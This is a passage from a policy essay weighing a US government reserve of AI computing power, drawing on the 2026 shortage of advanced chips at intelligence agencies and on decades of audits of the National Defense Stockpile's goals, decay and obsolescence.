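The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reported that in the spring of 2026 the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires a data centre with specialised liquid cooling and an enormous supply of electricity. The agencies had not set aside enough money for such data centres in earlier years.

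The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which still needed Congress's approval, and moved $800 million from other purposes to get some computing capacity sooner. Even with immediate approval, the agencies faced a long wait, because classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones and have stricter security, so cloud companies can't quickly convert their commercial sites.

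Four days after the New York Times published the story, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to ask for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that would be ready before the government needs it. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, while acknowledging "distinctions", and argued that it would likewise assure the government of access to a critical resource.

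Lehane wanted the capacity to be "refreshable" and under government control, and asked Congress to look beyond a single funding request. If Congress agreed, it would have to keep paying to replace the machines, whereas a government can buy tungsten once and then pay mostly for storage. In the letter, Lehane did not specify the reserve's size or cost, or how to decide who could use it in an emergency. He left Congress and the administration to work out the best way to fill the shortage.

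OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its newest models needed the chips that the agencies lacked, while Mythos, the model the NSA was using from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, could also run on the previous generation. Buying more Blackwells would have removed an obstacle to OpenAI's classified business, though it still needed a separate contract with the NSA. Officials had described the shortage independently of Lehane, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to look for evidence from someone else on how much capacity the government needs.

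Lehane's example of computing capacity that was in place in time is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Because Venado already existed, researchers there could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security work. Lehane calls o3 the "then-frontier" model, and it was one of the best available when OpenAI released it in April 2025. But Los Alamos announced o3's launch on Venado on 28 August, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, so the laboratory seems to have been a generation behind even with the machine in place. Venado was also an ordinary research machine with ordinary users, so it is better evidence for buying modern computers for daily work than for keeping some free for an emergency.

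### What Washington did after the letter

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ten days after Lehane's letter, although officials had probably been drafting it for some time. He gave senior officials 90 days to write a roadmap that would ensure all national security agencies "adequate access to advanced computing resources". The roadmap was to include new high-security AI data centres and a test range for military and intelligence uses of AI, if Congress provided the money. The deadline passed in early September, and the White House does not appear to have published a roadmap by early December.

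The memorandum orders a "strategic reserve" of people rather than compute. Officials are to recruit AI experts from outside government whom it can call on when needed. Trump also told agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system on which the military depends. Stockpiling chips would not prevent that kind of cut-off.

Paying for the computing has been harder. The Pentagon had partly based its fiscal 2027 plan on $350 billion that it hoped Congress would approve through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority. The AI Arsenal relied on this money, as did all of the $4.2 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the money the department would "not be able to buy as much or move as fast", according to MeriTalk, and that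 it might have to cut purchases of traditional weapons.

Later that month the White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion, mainly because of the war with Iran. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) found no money in the request dedicated to carrying out the AI directives. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from such funding, but it is easy to check that the request has no such budget line.

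By November, senior Republicans had given up on the full reconciliation package. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the money, about a fifth of the total, into the regular defence budget. Their priorities were drones, munitions and the Golden Dome missile defence system, so the AI Arsenal may well get only a small share. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November. Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reported on 23 November that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on defence appropriations, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. Congress had still not settled its spending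 almost eight weeks into the fiscal year.

The fate of the intelligence agencies' $9 billion is harder to follow, since the request was secret.

Congress has taken more interest in supervising data centres. In June, House appropriators added language to the defence spending bill that requires scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). The Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill would require a report by 2028 on a data-centre strategy, including private centres on military land (Field, 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). Nvidia usually releases a new chip every year, so by 2028 it will probably be two or three generations past Blackwell.

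### Computing time for researchers

Governments have gone further with computing for research. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers access to computers, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. A California law of September 2025 provided for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and asked for a report by the start of 2027. The work depends on the state budgeting money for it.

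These programmes exist because academics and small companies can't afford as much computing as large AI companies. They would be useful even if supply were abundant and nobody feared a war. Their managers award time to worthwhile projects and try to keep the machines busy, so they treat idle accelerators as waste.

A compute reserve, unlike a subsidy, has to change what happens when supply fails. Suppose a programme gives a university laboratory 100,000 free GPU-hours a year on a commercial cloud. The laboratory does more research, but if a cyberattack shuts down that cloud, it loses access along with every paying customer. The subsidy doesn't increase the country's supply in the emergency, and it might leave the country slightly worse off if more laboratories now depend on the same provider.

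The two aims can share a machine if the government may suspend research projects in an emergency. Britain comes closest to this among the foreign programmes. Its AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, mostly serves researchers, and in January 2025 the government promised to expand it twentyfold by 2030. The accompanying action plan distinguished computing that takes place in Britain from "sovereign" computing, which the public sector owns or allocates and can direct to national priorities. India subsidises GPU time that private companies rent to start-ups and researchers. This gives many users quick access to accelerators, but it does less to guarantee the government any capacity if those companies can't supply it.

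### The argument from oil

Nadaner and Gray, Newkirk and Lehane all appeal to the petroleum reserve. Lehane is the only one of them to apply the comparison to computing power as such, and he does so in a couple of sentences. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Compute is indispensable to important public tasks.
2. Its supply can fail suddenly.
3. A government can hold it ready for use.
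4. Holding it is worth the cost.
5. The government would hold and release it better than private users would.

Each could be true while another was false, and critics of compute reserves rarely reject all five.

Intelligence agencies' use of AI is the strongest evidence that compute is indispensable. AI helps them find communications intercepts that analysts have missed, and the military uses language models in Maven, a system that helps personnel choose targets. AI models have also become very good at finding flaws in software. A government defending a power grid against an attacker with such a model needs one too, along with enough accelerators to search thousands of programs in time.

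But an agency needs compute for a specific task with a deadline, and it can often do the task another way. The NSA could run Mythos on older chips. Some agencies could work on unclassified networks, at the risk of exposing secrets. A smaller model may be good enough, and much of the machines' normal work can wait. Oil also has substitutes, but a lorry fleet can't switch to them in a week. A case for a reserve would therefore have to identify tasks that would fail without the extra machines, and the published proposals contain little about this.

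The argument that supply could fail suddenly rests mostly on Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The Hoover group wanted insurance against a Chinese attack on or blockade of Taiwan, fighting in the South China Sea, an accidental clash in Korea, or a major natural disaster. South Korea matters because it makes much of the fast memory that accelerators need. Any of these events could stop deliveries within days, and a replacement factory takes years to build.

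Even so, a halt in chip deliveries would take effect more slowly than an oil embargo. A country that burns imported oil starts to run down its stocks on the first day of an embargo, but accelerators already installed would keep running. If 5% of them failed each year, the country would still have 95% of its capacity after a year without deliveries, though it would have lost the growth it was counting on. Losing that growth could hurt badly when demand is rising fast, but officials would have time to decide which users matter most.

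Compute could fail faster for other reasons, such as sabotage of a power station, a cyberattack on a cloud company, or a supplier's refusal to serve the military. Early in 2026 the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's technology for "any lawful use" led to a dispute, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain threat. A stock of chips would not help with such a refusal, since the government would still need a model to run on them. A data centre outside the affected grid or cloud would help in the other cases. The shortage of Blackwells in the spring arose because agencies had budgeted too little and worldwide demand for the best chips was very high, not because of a sudden failure.

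Supporters of government data centres have a good reply to the objection that computing hours can't be stored. They propose to have the building, power supply, security clearance and staff ready in advance, which take longest to arrange. The delay the intelligence agencies faced in May 2026 is direct evidence for this, because they could not get classified capacity quickly even with $9 billion.

A reserve also has to stay ready as chips change. The agencies' classified data centres were not adequate for the new chips. A reserve built in 2022 would have been ready for that year's accelerators but perhaps not for later ones, and Lehane proposes "refreshable" capacity to avoid this problem. The reserve's managers would need to guess how much power and cooling later chips will require, or rebuild the site every few years.

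The question of cost can be put as an inequality. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of the reserve, including the chips' loss of value, and $w$ the value of the ordinary work it does in a normal year. Let $q$ be the chance of a cut-off in any one year, $b$ the loss that the reserve would prevent in a cut-off, and $d$ the loss from interrupting its ordinary work. Leaving aside interest and attitudes to risk, the reserve is worth having if

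$$q\,(b - d) > c - w$$

A reserve with $9 billion of buildings and machines, the size of the intelligence request, would cost $1.8 billion a year if they lasted five years, before electricity and staff. If the machines stand idle and the chance of a cut-off is 5% a year, the reserve must prevent at least $36 billion of losses in each cut-off to justify its cost. If they do $1.5 billion worth of ordinary work a year, only $0.3 billion of the annual cost is left to justify, and the reserve needs to save $6 billion more in a cut-off than it loses by stopping that work.

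These numbers are only illustrative, but they explain why nearly everyone who proposes government machines wants to use them in peacetime. Peacetime use also weakens the argument for a reserve. When $w$ is larger than $c$, the machines are worth buying anyway, so the emergency adds nothing to the case for them. The more valuable the ordinary work is, the larger $d$ becomes and the harder its users will resist an interruption. Critics can fairly ask whether a full data centre would ever release capacity in practice. Defenders can answer that the military already takes over civilian aircraft and ships under standing agreements, although the owners know the terms in advance and are paid.

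That leaves the claim that government would manage a reserve better than private users. The best argument is that companies don't bear all the harm a shortage causes. Newkirk points out that no single firm captures most of the benefit of a more reliable supply, so each firm invests too little in it. In a shortage, a cloud company also has its own priorities. Anthropic has at times rationed use of its Claude chatbot in peak hours, and nothing obliges a company in that position to put hospitals or the power grid first. Dependence on private companies is a greater problem for classified work. Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, observes in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own and could not replicate.

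On the other side, private users know which chips they need, replace them promptly and lose money if they guess wrong. The Hoover group wanted a tax credit to help companies hold larger inventories, partly to disturb the market as little as possible. Governments have also let reserves run down, as happened with protective equipment before Covid-19. Both sides can cite the 2026 shortage of Blackwells. Supporters can point out that agencies could not count on commercial data centres for secret work, and critics can reply that agencies only discovered this because they had failed to plan for chips that Nvidia had announced in March 2024, more than two years before.

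## How planners decide what to hold and how much

Lehane asked Congress for strategic compute without giving an amount, but the managers of the National Defense Stockpile have to recommend a quantity for each material. Since 1988 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that works for the government, has done the calculations for them. Most of the steps would also work for compute, but the results depend heavily on a few assumptions that go out of date much sooner in computing.

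### The calculation

US law defines strategic and critical materials as those the country would need for military, industrial and essential civilian purposes in a national emergency but does not find or produce in sufficient quantities at home. The definition excludes gravel, which the country has in plenty, and gem diamonds, which nobody would need in an emergency. It includes metals such as cobalt and tin, and manufactured inputs such as TNT and high-purity carbon fibre.

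Planners then work through the following steps for each material, as Keys and the National Research Council describe them:

1. Choose the emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Biennial report on stockpile requirements*, it must be consistent with the conflict that the Defense Secretary uses for budgets and war plans. The current base case lasts four years. The first year contains the fighting and an attack on the United States, and industry spends the other three replacing what the war destroyed or used up.
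2. Estimate military demand. The Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, estimates losses of weapons and use of munitions. Models turn these into orders for each industry and add the orders that those industries place with their own suppliers.
3. Estimate essential civilian demand. IDA starts from a forecast of the whole economy and subtracts spending that the public could do without.
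4. Convert dollars into tonnes. For each industry, planners multiply output by a material consumption ratio, the amount of the material that the industry uses per dollar of output.
5. Estimate supply. Planners add domestic production to imports, after marking down each foreign country according to how willing and able it would be to deliver.
6. Subtract supply from demand. Any gap is a shortfall.
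7. Deduct what manufacturers could do for themselves. They might substitute another material, use less of the scarce one, or pay friendly countries extra to run idle plants.
8. Recommend a goal. The Defense Secretary reports to Congress every two years, and may ask for money to buy all, some or none of the amount.

For one material, steps 1 to 6 come to

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{4} \max\Big(0,\; M_t + C_t - H_t - \sum_i r_i F_{i,t}\Big)$$

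Here $M_t$ and $C_t$ are military and essential civilian demand in year $t$, and $H_t$ is home production. $F_{i,t}$ is what country $i$ would normally send, and $r_i$ is the planners' rating of that country, from 0 for an enemy to 1 for a dependable ally.

*National Defense Stockpile* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit, reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) modelled 148 materials in 2023 and found shortfalls in 99. Step 7 of the modelling process eliminated eleven of these, leaving 88 shortfalls worth $14.83 billion in total. Essential civilian users of 24 materials accounted for $12.21 billion of that sum, and military users of 69 materials for $2.41 billion. A stockpile for the armed forces alone would therefore cost about a sixth as much, so the choice of whose needs to cover is one of the most important in the calculation.

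The estimate that the stockpile covered about 6% of the shortfall is probably too high. Keys divided the value of the whole inventory by the value of the whole shortfall, but a surplus of one metal can't fill a gap in another.

The shortfall had also grown quickly. GAO counted 37 materials short in 2019, at a cost of $4.3 billion, and 99 in 2023, at a cost of $18.7 billion before the deductions in step 7. Part of the increase came from modelling more materials than the roughly 100 covered in 2019. Planners had also revised their assumptions after seeing how markets behaved in the pandemic.

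### An imaginary metal

In this example, the United States uses 12,000 tonnes of a metal a year. American mines supply 2,000 tonnes, an ally 4,000, a neutral country 3,000 and the future enemy 3,000. The armed forces need 2,000 tonnes in the year of fighting and 3,000 in each of the three recovery years. Essential civilian users need 7,000 tonnes a year throughout. Planners count on all of the ally's supply, 80% of the neutral country's and none of the enemy's. The table also shows what happens if they count on only 40% of the neutral country's supply and change nothing else.

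| Tonnes | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 9,000 | 10,000 | 39,000 |
| Supply, neutral country at 80% | 8,400 | 8,400 | 33,600 |
| Shortfall | 600 | 1,600 | 5,400 |
| Supply, neutral country at 40% | 7,200 | 7,200 | 28,800 |
| Shortfall | 1,800 | 2,800 | 10,200 |

The lower rating removes 1,200 tonnes a year, a tenth of the country's normal use, yet the goal rises by 89%. The goal is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either has a large effect on it. In this example, each 1% fall in supply raises the goal by about 6%.

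The same thing happens on the demand side. If planners keep the neutral country at 80% but decide that civilians can manage with 6,000 tonnes a year, the first-year shortfall disappears and the goal drops to 1,800 tonnes. Both assumptions are guesses about how people would behave in a war that hasn't happened, so reasonable officials could set goals that differ by more than a factor of five.

### How assumptions moved the goals

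The real goals have varied even more widely. Heivilin (1992), testifying to a Senate subcommittee for GAO in *National Defense Stockpile*, converted successive proposals to January 1991 prices. The reasons in the right-hand column come mainly from the National Research Council's history.

| Proposal | Value | Main change in assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Over $16 billion | Full mobilisation for a three-year war, with essential civilian needs included |
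| 1985 | About $0.6 billion | New ratings of foreign suppliers, evidently much more favourable |
| 1991 | Over $5 billion | Few trusted suppliers: Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean countries |
| 1992 | $3.3 billion | Smaller forces, a new civilian forecast and better ratings for foreign suppliers |
| 1992, Pentagon's alternative | $1.3 billion | A year of mobilisation, then a three-month war |

In 1973 the National Security Council (NSC) removed civilian needs from the calculation, deciding that the stock was for defence only and that imports would continue throughout an emergency. New presidential guidance in 1976 restored civilian needs and assumed a major war lasting three years. The 1979 proposal followed from those choices.

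The NSC staff led the study behind the 1985 proposal. GAO's *The Adequacy of the National Security Council Study for Setting National Defense* (1987) found that the study's results were very sensitive to its assumptions about supply and demand, and that its ratings of foreign suppliers differed greatly from those the Federal Emergency Management Agency had used in 1982. In the CIA's *National Defense Stockpile Goals Study*, a memo to the President's national security adviser, officials judged that the study was better than earlier ones in many respects, but that it was premature to base broad policy conclusions on it. GAO's *National Defense Stockpile* (1987) criticised the White House for not adequately reporting major disagreements about the assumptions. Congress barred any cut in the goals until October 1987.

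Politics may explain part of this dispute, since producers press for higher goals, but officials could also disagree honestly about whether a given country would keep selling during a war.

The assumed length of the war had an equally large effect in 1992. The 1979 Act still required the Pentagon to plan for a three-year global war, although the Soviet Union no longer existed. The Pentagon also offered its own scenario, with a stockpile goal well under half the size. Congress then ended the three-year rule for plans made after September 1994. In 2023 the House voted to bring back the requirement to plan for a three-year war with total mobilisation. Based on earlier experience, Keys thought this could triple the shortfall. The Code's list of amendments shows no such change.

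Planners usually changed several assumptions at once, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one. GAO asked the Pentagon to rerun the model for the 1992 figures with only one kind of input changed. Lower reliability ratings for a few countries raised the total goal by about half, and one country accounted for most of the increase. GAO had reported a much smaller effect the month before, because a programming error at the Pentagon had left that country's rating unchanged.

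State Department officials graded each country from one to six, but told GAO that the grades were valid for a few months at best. They also disliked how the Pentagon converted the grades into percentages. GAO accepted that a model requires numerical inputs, but wanted to see results for a wider range of values.

Old data caused just as much trouble. The model used more than 2,000 material consumption ratios, and those in the 1992 study were based on data more than ten years old. GAO compared 15 ratios with their levels a decade earlier. Three had more than quadrupled, three had fallen by more than three-quarters, six had roughly halved, and three had stayed about the same. Changing those 15 ratios within plausible limits lowered the total goal by as much as 29% or raised it by as much as 35%.

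The civilian assumptions were bolder than the military ones. The Pentagon's 1989 report assumed that Americans would buy half as many cars in the first year of a war, a quarter as many in the second and none in the third. Its 1995 report assumed that the government would relax limits on car exhaust, which removed the need to stockpile platinum for catalytic converters. A government at war might well do so, but the report also defended the assumption by citing the high price of platinum and "a very unlikely need". Those are good reasons not to buy platinum, but they don't justify recording that the country would need none. Including them in an estimate of need hides a spending decision from Congress, which never sees the risk it is accepting.

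The value of the stock the Pentagon recommended fell from $13 billion in 1989 to $24 million by 1995. Most of that fall reflected the end of the Cold War, but some reflected choices like the one about platinum. In 1999 planners also corrected an error that had been inflating their estimates of civilian demand.

### Delays and missing data

A good calculation of what to stockpile is of little use if nobody acts on it in time. The National Research Council found significant delays before changes in war plans reached the model, before the model's results became goals in law, and before the inventory matched those goals.

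Stockpile goals could take many years to change. In 1992 the goals in force were still an updated version of the 1979 goals, worth $19.1 billion. The Pentagon last recommended holding jewel bearings, the tiny hard bearings used in precision instruments, in its 1993 report. The goals in law included them until December 2001, and official reports kept listing a deficit of more than 53 million.

Purchases have also been slow. In 2021 the Pentagon recommended stockpiling 28 materials that were in shortfall. GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had signed contracts for one of them.

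Delay sometimes did no harm. In the 1990s, Congress kept some goals higher than the Pentagon's requirements, so the stockpile sold certain metals later than it otherwise would have. A few of those metals may have been worth keeping, though only by luck.

Missing data also limit the method. In 2023 the Pentagon wanted to model 263 materials but lacked the data for 115 of them. About three-quarters of these were specific to defence, such as the Kevlar in body armour, so the model was weakest on materials for which only the military could supply data. The Defense Logistics Agency surveyed the department in 2019, but only 1% of recipients replied. Contractors often didn't know where a material came from, or feared that disclosing the source could lose it to a competitor. In April 2026, according to GAO, the Pentagon ordered each relevant organisation to name one person responsible for this information.

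The model's results are also only advice. In 2005 it showed shortages of five materials in the base case and fifteen in a harsher one. The Pentagon recommended just three, all of which it had chosen through separate discussions among agencies.

### The same steps for compute

The statute covers materials, so its two conditions apply to computing only by analogy. Accelerators meet both conditions wherever an essential task depends on them, since most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Hours of computing, however, probably fail the second condition, because American data centres already produce more of them than any other country's. Hours for classified work are an exception, since only a few sites may do it.

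Next comes the scenario. Metals planners can use one war for every material because each war year affects them in roughly the same way. Compute can fail in several ways that have little in common:

| Emergency | What runs short | Who needs it | For how long | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan | New accelerators; installed ones keep running | The armed forces, and essential users whose needs are growing | Years, until other factories take over | Accelerators |
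| Cyberattack on a large cloud company | Computing hours, all at once | Hospitals, utilities and agencies on that cloud, and those repairing the damage | Days or weeks | GPU-hours at other sites before a deadline |
| Pandemic | Perhaps nothing at first, but demand jumps | Health agencies and researchers working on drugs and vaccines | Months or years | GPU-hours a month |
| Shortage of capacity | The newest chips and buildings that can house them | Agencies that ordered late | Until new sites open | Megawatts of secure data centre |

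A warehouse of chips would help in a blockade but do almost nothing in a week-long cyberattack. A capacity shortage like the intelligence agencies' in 2026 is hardly the kind of emergency the stockpile is meant for, and the remedy is a better budget or something closer to a buffer stock. A single requirement for "compute" that averaged these cases would probably suit none of them.

Planners next have to decide whose demand to count. If civilian needs account for most of the demand, as they do for metals, a reserve for hospitals, banks and power grids would have to be much larger than one for the Pentagon. Planners would also need an equivalent of the 1989 assumption about cars. They might assume that in a crisis the government could stop companies from generating videos or training their next model, and use the accelerators for essential work. Nobody has agreed to such a rule, but with one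 the country might need no extra accelerators.

The unit planners use to measure compute needs has to include a deadline. Suppose officials want to search 5,000 programs that control the power grid for security flaws, and each search takes 40 GPU-hours, for a total of 200,000. Running without a break, about 2,800 accelerators could finish in three days, while 280 could finish in a month. A requirement stated only in GPU-hours would leave out the deadline, which determines its cost. Because GPU-hours vary so much, planners would also have to state the memory, network and security clearance that the job requires.

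A tonne of tungsten goes into one shell or one machine tool, so planners add together the shortfalls of all four years. An accelerator can work on essential tasks month after month, so a compute reserve only has to cover the worst period, and the sum over years in the formula becomes a maximum. If manufacturers could reuse the imaginary metal in the same way, the goal would be 1,600 tonnes instead of 5,400. A longer emergency therefore doesn't by itself require a larger compute reserve.

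Demand for AI computing is growing much faster than demand for any metal. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's stock of AI computing power had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it quadruples in about 14 months. The fastest-growing of the metal ratios that GAO checked took most of a decade to quadruple.

In an invented example, essential users run 100,000 accelerators on the day a blockade stops deliveries, and 5% of the machines fail over the next year, leaving 95,000. If demand grows by 10% in that year, the users need 110,000 machines and are 15,000 short. If demand grows as fast as the world's stock of computing power, they need 330,000 and are 235,000 short, almost 16 times as many.

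Essential needs may well grow more slowly than the global figure, which includes the largest companies' competition to train new models. Hospitals, for example, don't use AI that way. But a defender facing an attacker with a newer model might need far more computing than last year to keep up. Software improvements reduce the need by cutting the hours each task takes. Planners would have to guess the size of all three effects.

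The stockpile's timetable would make those guesses worse. Requirements reports come out two years apart, and a stock growing 3.3-fold a year becomes almost eleven times as large in that time. The ratios in the 1992 study were over ten years old. A planner in 2026 with data that old would be using figures from 2016, the year before Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A compute requirement would need a fresh estimate at least every year. Congress would also do better to keep the scenario out of the statute, since the stockpile's three-year war scenario stayed in law after the enemy it was meant for no longer existed.

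Compute planners could count supply much more easily than planners who have to track 263 materials. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses, and the government could require its suppliers to report it, which would avoid another survey with a 1% response rate. Those records cover only ordinary use, so agencies would still have to work out which tasks they would run in a crisis, and by when.

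Heivilin advised the Pentagon to rely less on single figures and to give Congress a range for each threat. For compute, the range would be very wide. Suppose that in the hypothetical blockade American companies run another 5 million accelerators, and the government has a right to use 5% of them. Those 250,000 accelerators would cover even the larger shortfall, so the requirement would be zero. Without that right, the requirement would be between 15,000 and 235,000. Planners can't do much about the growth rate, but Congress could settle the government's claim on commercial accelerators before the government orders chips for the reserve.

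## Obsolescence and the cost of holding a reserve

An agency that bought 15,000 accelerators in case of a blockade of Taiwan would have to keep them useful without knowing when or whether the blockade would come. The managers of the National Defense Stockpile have had the same problem since the 1940s, and auditors have documented how well they have managed it. Stored goods can decay, or they can become obsolete when factories switch to a purer grade or a different form, or when the need for them disappears. Metals rarely decay and usually take decades to become obsolete. Accelerators don't decay much either, but better ones replace them about every two years.

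### Physical decay

By the early 1980s some of the stockpile's cobalt had oxidised on the surface. According to GAO's *Surface Oxidation of National Defense Stockpile Cobalt Does Not Adversely Affect Its Use*, an industry study found that the oxide should do no harm, even in turbine blades and other moving parts in the hottest section of a jet engine, as long as alloy makers knew about it in advance.

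Medicines keep less well. *The Strategic and Critical Materials Stockpile Will Be Deficient for Many Years* (Staats, 1978), a GAO audit, reports that in 1973 the Food and Drug Administration tested 105 lots of the stockpile's quinine, a malaria drug, and quinidine, a heart drug. Forty-two lots missed some requirement by too little to be rejected. Ten others, which included about 13% of the quinine sulphate, had degraded so far that the agency recommended destroying them. Five years later those ten were still in the stockpile, recorded as usable drugs worth about $2.4 million.

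The standard remedy for decay is rotation, in which managers sell or use the oldest lots while they are still good and replace them with fresh ones, keeping the average age low. The Stock Piling Act provides for this. Rotation costs little when a good has regular buyers, such as hospitals that use a medicine every day, but federal stocks of masks and medicines have still expired.

Rotation also requires managers to know the condition of their goods. Stockpile inspectors mostly looked for mould, rust or discolouration, and seldom tested a material after delivery. In 1974 three drug companies bought more than 500,000 pounds of opium gum based on its recorded morphine content. In 38 of the 41 lots, their tests found less morphine than recorded. The opium may have weakened in storage or the original analysis may have been wrong, but in either case the government didn't know how much morphine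 it owned.

Accelerators should keep better in storage than opium. A chip doesn't wear while it is switched off, and a cool, dry warehouse protects it from most corrosion. Some of the parts around it do age, such as the capacitors on the circuit board and the soft material that carries heat to the cooler. Managers would have to power up a sample of boards now and then to check that they still work, and update their firmware. The manufacturer's warranty would probably expire before the boards were used. These problems are minor, and a stored accelerator would most likely still work long after it became obsolete.

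### The wrong grade or form

In 1978 the stockpile had a market value of $8.6 billion. Staats's figures allow a rough division of it:

| Part of the stock | Value |
|---|---|
| Counted towards a goal, in the right form, and up to specification on paper | $3.7 billion |
| Counted towards a goal, but in the wrong form | $0.85 billion |
| Counted towards a goal, but below specification | $0.06 billion |
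| Outside any current goal | about $4.0 billion |

Only about 43% of the stock by value was therefore the right material, in the right form and officially up to standard. This figure understates the usable stock in one respect, because it excludes $234 million of material that was in the wrong form but more refined than the goal required. But it also overstates the stock's quality, because the government's records generally still listed a material as up to standard if it had met the old specification. The government had bought most of the stock before 1959 and had since revised the specifications for at least 75 materials. Officials in the branch that ran the warehouses said their staff lacked the expertise to judge whether the materials would still serve in an emergency.

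Most of the material stockpiled in the wrong form was too raw. Aluminium smelters need alumina, a powder refined from bauxite ore. The stockpile had no alumina, so planners counted surplus bauxite as covering 56% of the shortage. Refineries would have had to process that bauxite in wartime, but the stockpile goals already assumed that every domestic refinery would be at full capacity. On the planners' own assumptions, the smelters would not have had that alumina when they needed it.

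The stockpile's tantalum powder was its closest equivalent to an old chip. The government bought it in the late 1960s for making capacitors, small components that store electric charge. By March 1976 officials knew that manufacturers could use it only if they went back to obsolete methods, yet it made up 82% of the tantalum metal in stock and still counted towards the goal. Powder of current quality would have been worth about $9 million, but the old powder was worth only about $3 million, roughly its scrap value. In about ten years it had lost two-thirds of its value relative to current powder, or some 10% a year.

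Managers can sometimes upgrade such material by processing it into a better grade or a more finished form, but converting the surplus bauxite to alumina would have cost almost $500 million. Officials also hesitated to reprocess the tantalum, because capacitor technology was still changing and the new material might go out of date too.

The largest upgrading effort was the programme begun in 1982 to turn ores into ferroalloys, the form steelmakers use. By April 1989, officials had reported spending $129.3 million on it, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the National Defense Stockpile* (1991). Heivilin concluded in 1993 that buying more of these alloys was neither necessary nor economical. The stock by then far exceeded requirements, and foreign producers sold the alloys for less. The programme may have lasted so long because it helped American ferroalloy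 producers.

An old accelerator cannot be upgraded into a newer one, so the only remedy for an outdated chip is rotation, which means selling it and buying a replacement. The cost of rotation depends on the old chip's sale price. Accelerators can be the wrong grade even when they work perfectly, as the intelligence agencies found in the spring of 2026.

### When the need disappears

The early stockpile contained goose down and whale oil as well as minerals and rubber, according to *Current Operational Practices of the National Defense Stockpile*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 study. Neither was on the long list of materials the Pentagon requested in 1989, but that list still included asbestos, three kinds of vegetable tannin used on leather, and thorium nitrate. By 1992 Heivilin saw no need to keep any of these, but thorium nitrate had an official goal until December 2001.

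Stockpile managers may not notice when a material is no longer needed. The Pentagon continued to recommend holding mica, a mineral insulator, until one of the armed services mentioned that it no longer needed any. Market price is also an unreliable guide to need. Official reports assigned no monetary value to the stockpile's quartz crystal, yet in 2007 quartz was one of only two materials that managers were deliberately keeping. Similarly, an old accelerator could be worthless to cloud companies but essential to a military system that runs only on that chip.

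Materials that had lost their purpose often stayed in the stockpile for decades. In August 1990 it held 34 surplus items worth about $1.5 billion, and 21 of them had been surplus for 20 years or more. The Inspector General wanted officials to sell them within five years to save on storage and avoid further loss of value. The Pentagon replied that laws, an understanding with tin-producing countries and the risk of upsetting markets made this impossible for some items.

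Mercury shows how far the value of a stored good can fall. It had many uses when the government bought it for the stockpile, but other materials later replaced it in batteries, latex paint, thermometers and lamps (Sheaffer, *Mercury*, US Geological Survey, 2026). Mercury is also toxic, and the government stopped selling its stock in 1994 because of the environmental risk (WaterWorld, *Government seeks solutions for long-term mercury storage*, 2001). The Defense National Stockpile Center acknowledged in its *Final Mercury Management Environmental Impact Statement* that the country no longer needed the metal for defence. The *Mercury Export Ban Act of 2008* then prohibited federal agencies from selling mercury or giving it away, except to each other for storage.

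At $50 a kilogram, the average price of American imports in 2024, the stockpile's 4,408 tonnes of mercury would be worth about $220 million. In practice the mercury is a liability, because the government has to pay to guard it. The Joint Munitions Command's *HWAD Mercury Consolidation Project* (2010) describes plans to consolidate the flasks at the Hawthorne Army Depot after more than 50 years in storage. Surplus accelerators are far less dangerous, but the law could narrow their market too. American export controls already limit which countries may buy advanced chips, so an agency selling old ones would have to find buyers elsewhere.

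Keys illustrates the risk of obsolescence with a June 1946 speech by Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, who warned that military stockpiles "can become junk because of a single scientific development". The law partly addresses this risk by allowing the stockpile's managers to fund research into new materials and more efficient production. But it gives no role to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose staff follow new weapons and industrial processes. Keys suggests that Congress, or the stockpile's board on its own authority, could involve that office.

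A compute reserve would need such an office from the start, because somebody would have to know which chips were coming, what power and cooling they would need, and which AI models would run on them.

### How fast accelerators age

Nvidia's published specifications show how quickly one generation of chips overtakes another. The table lists each chip's performance in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, and its maximum power draw.

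| Accelerator | Announced | Calculations per second | Power | Calculations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 trillion | 400 watts | 0.8 trillion |
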